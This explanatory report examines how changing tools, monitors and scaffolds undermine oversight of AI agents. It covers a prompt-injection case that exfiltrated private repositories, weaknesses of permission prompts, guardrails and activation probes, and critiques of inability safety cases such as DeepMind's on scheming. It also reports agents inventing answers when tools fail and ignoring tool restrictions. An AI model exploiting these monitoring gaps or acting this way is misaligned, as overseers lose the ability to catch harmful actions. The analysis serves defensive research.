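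Suppose the purchasing agent has 20 tools. Six read company records, five others read emails or websites, and none can send messages. The company then adds a tool that emails suppliers to confirm receipt of their invoices. This creates 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of three tools that can together read company records, read emails or websites, and send messages, where previously there were none, although a reviewer would see the new tool as a harmless courtesy.

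This has happened outside the laboratory. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes attackers who placed malicious files in public code repositories in 2025. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, the text redirected it to a second tool, which took data out of private repositories, even though each tool worked as intended.

The company can find this problem without studying all 1,330 sets of three tools. It can label each tool with whichever of the three properties it has, then check whether the whole collection has all three. These labels can go out of date like any other approval. A useful agent also often needs all three properties, in which case the company has to control how data moves between the tools.

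ETDI includes a basic check that tracks chains of tool calls and enforces lists of permitted and forbidden pairs. However, an agent can easily get around a rule about adjacent calls by accident. If the rules forbid emailing directly after reading a supplier's record, the agent may look up a date in between and still have the record in its context when it sends the email.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that tracks data instead. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. The purchasing company could require that the account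 number in any payment come from its supplier register, not from an email.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, a modest drop from the 84% completed by an undefended system. But people must write and maintain its policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this is a burden and that users may tire of approving exceptions.

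Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the inputs of each tool call against rules written in a small policy language. For example, a rule might allow payments only to listed suppliers and only below a certain amount. In its original tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%.

These figures measure protection against planted instructions while the tools stay the same. Both systems, like the proofs of Ciliberto and colleagues, rely on a correct description of what each tool does, so if the vendor changed the default of `draft_payment`, neither system would detect it.

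### Approval fatigue

Many of these remedies end with a person reading a request and deciding whether to approve it. The MCP specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Anthropic has published data on how well human approval works for coding agents.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic report. The high rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved refusal.

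In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and missed only six that a person had refused. Anthropic published these numbers while arguing for auto mode. The testers were not protecting their own code, and people may do better when they are. The classifier's advantage may also be smaller on realistic cases. In an earlier and much smaller test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which a real agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly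 treated the user as having consented.

Content binding can make oversight worse if it produces many trivial requests. A person who has approved ten spelling corrections is likely to approve `submit` as well. One solution is to ask only about changes that could matter, such as new parameters, new tools or wider scopes. The software would have to decide which changes those are, but an edit to a tool's description can look trivial and still change how the model uses the tool.

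People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections will be about quality rather than safety. Requests to review a changed tool would also be rare for most agents. Twenty servers produce about nine record changes a month, while a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Tool changes are more likely to be read properly if the software sends them to an administrator as a separate task, with the differences marked, than if they appear in the same stream of prompts.

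### Permission growth on phones and in browsers

Phone makers have dealt with changing permissions for much longer. An Android app lists the permissions it requests, and each update can add more. *A Longitudinal Study of App Permission Usage across the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) compared snapshots of the store over 20 months. In every three-month period, about 25,000 of the store's more than 1.6 million apps, or roughly 1.6%, requested additional "dangerous" permissions, the kind that protect sensitive data. Free apps and very popular apps were more likely to do so.

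Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user had granted one permission in a group, an app update could obtain others in that group without asking. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) examined about 2.9 million app releases. More than 17% of apps had at some point gained a dangerous permission this way, and the apps used over 56% of the permissions they gained. The purchasing company had the same problem with `submit`, which was added to a category that somebody had already approved.

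Showing users every permission did not work well either. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

Google's Chrome browser is stricter about updates. If a new version of an extension needs permissions that would trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. This works because an extension has to go through the browser to read a page or a user's history, so Chrome can enforce the declared permissions. An MCP client, however, can only refuse to send a call to a remote server. It cannot limit what the vendor's code does with a call it receives or with a bank credential that the vendor already holds.

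Android permissions can also expire. Since 2020, Android has removed sensitive permissions from apps the user has not opened for a few months. This is useful for forgotten apps and needs no decision from the user. The same rule would remove an agent's access to tools it has stopped using, but it would not have affected `draft_payment`, which the purchasing agent used every day.

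## How monitors lose coverage and accuracy

A monitor can catch an action that a permission rule wrongly allows, because it examines what the agent is doing as well as which tool it is using. But the monitor's developers tested it on records of particular tools, in a particular format and volume. If the tools, format or volume change, the monitor may miss more harmful actions or raise too many alerts for people to read.

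### How an action passes through a monitor

Suppose the purchasing company replaces its alert for a single payment tool with a monitor that checks everything the agent does. Stopping a harmful payment then takes six steps:

1. The company's software logs the call, with the tool's name, inputs and result.
2. A program converts the log into a form the monitor can read, such as a page of text. This form is called the representation.
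3. The monitor scores the action, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alert.
5. A person or a more capable AI model reviews the alert.
6. Someone responds, for example by cancelling the payment or pausing the agent.

Every step has to work. Say the company logs 95% of harmful actions, the monitor flags 90% of those, reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged ones, and the response comes in time for 90% of what they recognise. The company then stops:

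0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 62%

The 90% flagging rate alone makes the system look much better than it is. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, criticises AI companies' published results for this reason. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers construct to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before then. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees independently flagged, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

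### Actions that never reach the log

Suppose the finance team gives the purchasing agent a web browser that is already logged in to the bank, so that it can download statements. The company's software logs only MCP calls, so if the agent makes a payment on the bank's website, the monitor has nothing to score. A new test of the monitor would still give a flagging rate of 90%, because the company builds its tests from logged actions.

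A complete log of the agent's calls can also fail to show what those calls did. The log looks the same after the vendor changes the default of `draft_payment`, so the company would also have to log the bank's record of each transaction.

### Logs in an unfamiliar format

Many monitors are guardrail models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) tested several of them on material unlike their training data. It used F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a guardrail catches most harmful cases and raises few false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open guardrail, scored between 66 and 86 on ordinary prompts and responses, but 10 on ATBench, a collection of long agent logs. PolicyGuard-4B, which specializes in detecting policy violations, scored 88 on a benchmark of such violations and 7 on ATBench. These benchmarks differ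 in their cases as well as their formats, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

The guardrails were also badly calibrated, meaning their confidence did not match how often they were right. Each public guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one of the three unfamiliar benchmarks. Many companies block actions that a guardrail labels harmful with high confidence, allow those it labels safe with high confidence, and send the rest to a reviewer. If a guardrail confidently labels a harmful action safe, the action goes ahead without review.

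To try to fix this, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and produced several versions of each, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. They trained Qwen3Guard to treat versions of the same case alike, and penalised it more for overconfidence than for underconfidence. The resulting model scored 66 on ATBench, and its calibration gap fell from 49 points to 8. Without the step that aligns the versions, the score was 43, and without the confidence penalty, the gap was 26 points. Performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The training data were mostly synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the model can handle entirely new tools.

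### Activation probes in Gemini

An activation probe is a monitor that needs much less compute. As a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and researchers train it on texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The model computes the activations anyway, so running the probe takes very little extra compute.

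*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security questions. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt, and Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs on Gemini. But the team found that existing probe designs failed when prompts became much longer.

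The simplest design scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and n is the number of tokens. Because the score is an average over all tokens, a harmful request affects it less in a longer prompt. For example, suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 0.001 when the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

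Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution but can cause false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token independently had a one in a million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues developed several designs to deal with this:

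- MultiMax uses several scoring functions, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each.
- The rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. One odd token has less influence this way, and text outside the window cannot dilute a harmful passage.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, generated about 2,500 designs. The two that the team selected both resembled MultiMax.

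The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They set each probe's alarm threshold using only short prompts, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They then tested the probes at those thresholds on other data, including ordinary long prompts, mostly computer code, that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
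|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |

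The simple average and this version of MultiMax had the same false-alarm rate on short prompts. On long prompts, MultiMax flagged 82% of the harmless ones, which an operator would notice almost immediately. The simple average missed nearly every long attack while raising fewer false alarms than before, so an operator who saw only the number of alerts might conclude that the monitor had improved.

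With two approaches, probes missed far fewer attacks in long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The rolling attention probe missed only 3% without being trained on any long prompts.

When an attack emerged over several turns of a conversation, a better design helped but still left many attacks undetected. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of these attacks and the simple average missed 63%, although both had been trained on such conversations. No probe was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad reliability requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

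They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. It works only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range when the probe is likely to be wrong. The simple-average probe's scores evidently did not do this on long prompts.

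### Probes that predict tool use

The Gemini probes monitor what users ask for, while Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of the bank Barclays built probes that monitor what an agent is about to do. In *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), one probe predicts whether the agent's next step requires a tool, and the other predicts whether the coming tool call is low, medium or high risk. Another program first breaks down the agent's activations from just before it acts into features that a person can inspect. The probes read these features instead of the raw activations, which makes them somewhat less accurate but makes their alerts easier to explain.

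The probes were trained on Nemotron, a collection of agent records from the chip company NVIDIA. They were then tested, with no retraining or threshold changes, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with different tools and a different format. The table shows how often the probes gave the correct answer for two open models.

| Probe | Model | New Nemotron records | BFCL |
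|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Is a tool needed? | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| How risky is the call? | GPT-OSS 20B | 90.3% | 46.6% |
| How risky is the call? | Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 43.7% |

Tatsat and Shater's own figures give reason to doubt their interpretation of the first two rows as evidence that the tool-need signal transfers to new data. The error rates they report for the two agents imply that about 88% of BFCL steps required a tool, compared with about half of Nemotron steps. A probe that always answered "yes" would therefore have been right about 88% of the time on BFCL, as good as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma one. It would have been right only about half the time on Nemotron, so the probes did detect something useful there. These percentages don't show whether they still did on BFCL.

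The fall in the risk probe's accuracy also needs interpretation. Nearly nine in ten Nemotron tool calls were low risk, so a probe could be right most of the time by rating every call low risk. The GPT-OSS probe did better than that, identifying 49 of 69 high-risk calls. But in a BFCL example about share trading, it rated all five steps high risk, including one that only looked up account information. Such errors are cautious, but they would give reviewers a lot of unnecessary work.

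Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels to Nemotron's tools using groups of keywords and typical tools, then used judgement to place BFCL's tools in the same levels. Labels can also go out of date. If a company rates its tools by name, `draft_payment` will keep its low-risk label after the vendor adds `submit` to it, and a monitor retrained on those labels will learn the wrong risk level for the tool.

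Both probe studies are only indirect evidence about changing tools, because they compare performance across datasets and don't follow a live agent while its tools change. They show that error rates can change greatly with the input, but not how quickly a deployed monitor becomes less accurate. Anthropic's replay of its own incidents tested monitors on real agent actions, but no tool had changed in those incidents.

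Changing the model can also weaken a monitor, even if the tools stay the same. A probe will usually need retraining because a new model has different activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less for text-based monitors to read.

### More alerts than people can review

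A monitor can remain fairly accurate and still become useless because it produces too many alerts. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, almost all of them harmless, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.5% of them:

100,000 × 0.5% = 500 alerts a day

The company then adds new tools. The agents now make 400,000 calls a day, and because the monitor is less familiar with the new tools, its false-alarm rate rises to 1%:

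400,000 × 1% = 4,000 alerts a day

The false-alarm rate has only doubled, but there are eight times as many alerts. If each takes five minutes to review, 500 alerts are a day's work for six people, and 4,000 would need 48. If the company still has six reviewers and they choose alerts at random, they will read one in eight. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful calls, they will review only about 11% of all harmful calls.

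The reviewers could instead spend 38 seconds on each alert, but they would probably miss more harmful calls. The company could also raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.125%, which would bring alerts back to 500 a day, but the monitor would then flag fewer harmful calls too.

OpenAI has reported far fewer alerts than a 0.5% false-alarm rate would produce. According to IT Brief Australia, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest level. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, just ten million sessions would have produced 50,000 alerts. People can easily review the roughly seven alerts a day that OpenAI reported, but the low number does not show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

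Other AI systems can reduce the load by examining alerts before people do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers (activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response. Each additional filter can discard a real incident, so the company has to test the layers together.

The environment can also change how quickly people need to respond. Suppose the purchasing company reviews its alerts every evening and its bank sends payments the next morning, so the reviewers have time to cancel a bad payment. If the bank switches to instant transfers, the monitor will be just as accurate, but the reviewers will only see its alerts after the payments have gone. GovAI recommends that AI companies publish the delay between an attack and its detection, because their monitors for internal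 agents often review actions after the agents have taken them.

### Retesting a monitor

A company can find gaps in its logs by keeping a coverage inventory, which is a list of every route through which an agent can act. Part of the purchasing company's inventory might look like this:

| Route | Does the company log it? | When did it last test the monitor on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier lookup | Yes | After the latest update |
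| `draft_payment` | Yes | Before the vendor added `submit` |
| Web browser | No | Never |

The company should compile the list from the agent's credentials and network access, because a list of approved tools would include the browser but might not show that it is logged in to the bank.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about monitoring. Coverage is the first of the six claims it lists. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. These proposals would reveal missing coverage, but no one has yet measured how much harm they prevent.

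Researchers have tested monitors on held-out cases more thoroughly, though mostly outside tool use. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots by training each one on three of six tasks and testing it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The paper's probe had an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good and bad cases.

The developer of a tool monitor could do the same by leaving some tools out of the training data and testing the monitor on them. The result would estimate how well the monitor handles its next unfamiliar tool, provided that tool resembles the ones left out. Setting the thresholds on the test data would make the result too favourable. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by using different kinds of data to set their thresholds and to test the probes.

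After an update, the company can also check that the monitor still catches known harmful examples, called canary cases. Suppose the monitor normally catches 90% of them, and the company runs 50 after each update and investigates if the monitor catches 40 or fewer. If the catch rate is still 90%, the company will investigate about 2.5% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 70%, it will investigate about 96% of the time. With only ten canary cases, the expected number of catches would drop from nine to seven, a difference that chance could easily produce.

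Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes how Apollo creates labelled test cases for comparing monitors by inserting failures into records of real coding agents. The failures come from a library of more than 40 types, some based on actual incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors with synthetic attacks. These tests evaluate the monitors themselves, but they do not establish that rerunning the same cases after every tool update would catch a loss of accuracy in time.

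Canaries written before an update can miss a new parameter such as `submit`, so the company has to write new ones whenever a tool gains an ability. The canaries should also go through the whole process, starting with a real call on a dummy account. If the company inserts a ready-made log entry instead, it will not learn from the test whether its software has stopped logging some calls.

Checking for false alarms is easier because it requires no harmful examples. The company can run the monitor on a day of ordinary calls through the new tool, count the alerts and estimate the reviewers' workload before giving the tool to every agent.

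Finally, the company has to decide what to do when the monitor encounters something unfamiliar. A simple rule would be to hold any call that uses a tool, parameter or log format the monitor hasn't been tested on. This rule wouldn't depend on the monitor's confidence. Like a list of permitted parameters, though, it would stop a call that uses `submit` but miss a changed default.

Pham and colleagues tested the alternative of referring cases when the monitor is unsure. On ATBench, their calibrated guardrail referred 27% of cases, compared with 66% without the confidence training. Even at the lower rate, agents that make 100,000 unfamiliar calls a day would generate 27,000 referrals, so most would have to go to a stronger model instead of a person.

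## When test results no longer describe the deployed agent

Monitors and permission rules are meant to stop harmful actions that an agent is able to take. An inability argument is the stronger claim that the agent could not do the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. The evidence usually comes from capability tests, in which a model attempts dangerous or difficult tasks and fails. But each test measures the model with particular tools, memory and surrounding software (which researchers call a scaffold or harness). If any of these changes, the same model may succeed at a task it used to fail.

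### What a failed test proves

Apollo Research divides a system's capabilities into three sets, each contained in the next:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Contextual capabilities are what the system can do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances on its own. Apollo gives the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any possible affordances.

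Before the vendor's update, the purchasing agent had the absolute capability to make a payment, because the model could fill in a payment form, but it lacked the contextual capability, because it had no tool for sending one. If it could have found and used a banking password in the company's files, payments would already have been among its reachable capabilities.

A failed test shows at most that the system, as set up at the time, could not do the task. The model might still succeed with better tools or a better scaffold. For this reason, the evaluation organisation METR treats its published measurements of AI agents as lower bounds, as Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. An inability argument instead needs an upper bound on what the agent could do.

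The purchasing company's argument relied on a limit of its tools. An inability argument can instead rely on a limit of the model. A vendor's update does not make the model itself more capable, but the argument still fails if tools, memory or a scaffold can make up for what the model lacks.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case of this second kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of the case. The review took a team of six about four person-months.

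The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two branches support it:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is operating.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supports the first branch with published research and its own threat modelling, and the second with the model's poor results on test tasks. If both are true, the conclusion follows without DeepMind having to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder.

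Barrett and colleagues challenge the first branch with two accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both accidents required an affordance, namely access to a channel through which a single change took effect at once on a huge scale, but neither required stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

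The second branch depends on what "Gemini 2.5 Pro" refers to. DeepMind did not specify whether the claim covers only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. It also did not say how much autonomy the model has or what happens when someone updates it. Barrett and colleagues therefore described a realistic deployment themselves, with eleven components, including a memory store, a gateway to tools, safety monitors and the people who assign and review the work. By their account, DeepMind's evaluations test only one of these components, the language model.

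The agent's other components could supply some of what the model lacks. If the model cannot work out where it is running, it may find the answer in a system prompt, a retrieved document or a note from an earlier session. If it cannot conceal a complicated plan, it may still spread the plan over many small steps, none suspicious enough to trigger a monitor. DeepMind's test results could therefore be accurate for the model but underestimate what the agent can do.

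This is an untested argument, since the reviewers did not build a Gemini agent that gained either ability. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have a fuller, unpublished description of the system. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

### How long the case is valid

DeepMind limited its conclusion to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues consider this boundary too informal, because nothing measurable determines when the case stops applying. They recommend that a developer justify the period of validity and also state:

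- validity boundaries, which are the model version, deployment context and capability levels within which the case holds
- reassessment triggers, such as a model update, a jump in test results, a wider deployment or new information about threats
- a process for collecting near misses and odd behaviour in use and revising the risk assessment accordingly

A boundary of this kind might limit the case to one version of Gemini with twelve listed tools, no memory between sessions and no internet access. Someone could check each of those conditions on any given day. DeepMind's own phrase, "internal deployment", would be harder to check because it could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

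Four months is also a long time here because DeepMind is trying to improve the abilities that the model is supposed to lack. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and so do the planning and creativity that stealth requires.

### How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

Starace measured how far scores move when the model stays the same. The experiment used five models and GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model answered the questions with three scaffolds:

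- a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a team of three roles (planner, actor and reviewer), all filled by the same model
- a written plan, followed by a separate phase in which the model carries it out

The largest difference between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes runs that a software fault cut short, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the difference was only 6 points.

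The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the scaffold. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because either way the agent could do more with the same model.

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. If a developer required extra safeguards at a score of 50%, the choice of scaffold would determine whether the model needed them.

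*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much weaker scaffold effects when it tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds only 0.3%. The scaffold mainly affected the cost. One likely reason for its small effect on success is that even the plainest scaffold gave the agent a command line, which it could already use to search and edit files. The other scaffolds added dedicated tools for those jobs, which were convenient but didn't let the agent do anything new.

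*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cautions that many published gaps come from single runs and so may be partly due to chance. Its own repeated runs did show real effects for particular model-scaffold pairs, including one of 14 points, but their direction varied by model. Studies also disagree on whether the problem will fade. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that complex scaffolds generally add less as models improve, but on Starace's harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most.

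An inability argument has to allow for the largest gain that anyone could plausibly achieve, so a small average effect does little to support it. On tests that measure safety directly, too, one scaffold can have a much larger effect than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored six models 60,112 times on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two common scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. A third, which splits each question into parts and sends them to separate calls of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

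That average combines large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the effect may be a measurement artifact, because the scaffold often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before they reached the model, and question format alone can change scores by 5 to 20 points. Even with these large changes, scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, so a similarly low share in the software tests does not rule out a large effect on one model. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately.

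### Agents that receive changed tools

An agent can also perform worse when its tools change. Liu and colleagues found that developers had modified or removed more than half of the tools in their sample, and they built MCPEvol-Bench to measure how such changes affect agents. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 MCP servers, with 1,272 tools in total, as a developer might. In each round it made one kind of change, such as adding a tool or rewording a description, and it had to keep the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted the same 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

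| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Qwen3.5-9B's score barely changed because it was so low to begin with. The three strong models scored nearly the same on the original servers, but Opus 4.6 was by far the steadiest when the tools changed. Testing only on the original servers would not have shown this difference.

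Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13, and removing unneeded parameters raised them slightly. Unfortunately, additions and rewritten descriptions were also the most common changes in the npm packages that Liu and colleagues studied.

In one example, the original description of a train ticket search tool allowed a city name, and the agent used one to find every morning train from Beijing to Shanghai. The new description added that another tool could supply station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although searching by city name would still have worked.

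Most of the extra mistakes were of this sort. Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while malformed calls and poor choices of tool did not increase significantly. A company that checks only whether its agent's calls are valid would therefore miss most of the extra mistakes.

The tasks themselves may account for part of the decline. Liu and colleagues wrote them for the original servers and kept only those that seemed solvable, so the tasks were likely to fit any other version less well. They also tested the three strong models on 50 real past versions of servers, and scores were 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. This confirms that results depend on the version, but it does not confirm that updates make tools harder to use, because the models did worse on the older versions.

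Lower task success is not an oversight failure. An agent that misses some trains is less useful, but it has not exceeded its permissions or evaded a monitor, and its weakness would, if anything, support an inability argument. Some models released since this experiment may cope better. Even so, a test score obtained with one version of the tools can be quite inaccurate for the next.

### Training agents on altered tools

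Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to oversight, which is whether an agent follows the current instructions for a tool when they conflict with what it learned in training. Their framework, OpenAgent, covers four kinds of shift:

- in queries, when users phrase requests differently or leave out necessary details
- in actions, when tools have new names, rules or dependencies
- in observations, when tools return errors, empty results or unfamiliar formats
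- in domain, when all of these change together, as when an agent moves from looking up addresses to booking medical appointments

Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, learned to do simple place searches and calculations. One learned by imitating 6,050 worked examples (fine-tuning), and the other by receiving rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Both scored close to perfect while the tools stayed the same, but did worse after many of the changes to the tools.

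The table shows the fine-tuned model's results on the hardest test of each type. The first three rows show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unchanged tools. The last row shows the share of impossible tasks that the model correctly declined.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
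| A tool's reply directs the agent to a different tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Two tools must now run in the opposite order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| A necessary tool fails and has no substitute | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to all of these changes. The fine-tuned model had learned to associate a tool's name with a task, and it kept calling the tool even when the description prohibited this. The version trained by reinforcement learning responded more to tool descriptions and replies, but it too did much worse when the order of the tools was reversed. When a tool broke down, it failed in a different way, often acknowledging that the tool was unavailable and then making up an answer.

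For the last column, Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training examples by inserting unexpected replies, creating impossible tasks that the model should decline, and rewording the names and descriptions of tools. Each alteration helped mainly with its own kind of problem. For example, training with only the impossible tasks raised correct refusals to 99.2%, but accuracy still fell by 38.9 points when a tool's description forbade its use. Developers therefore cannot assume that this training will prepare an agent for types of change it did not include.

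Some of these failures would matter for oversight. If the vendor of `draft_payment` added "do not use for new suppliers" to the description, an agent that recognised only the name would ignore the restriction. The experiment shows how training can produce this weakness, but not how common it is in current frontier agents, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024 and the tasks were simple and artificial.

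### Agents that learn from experience

Giving an agent a memory can help it cope with new tools. In MCPEvol-Bench, a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the altered servers from 6.24 to 6.71. But the memory keeps changing after testing ends, and it can change the agent's behaviour as well as its success rate.

In the coding experiment by Shao and colleagues, the agent refused far fewer harmful requests after saving its own strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though nobody had tried to corrupt the strategies.

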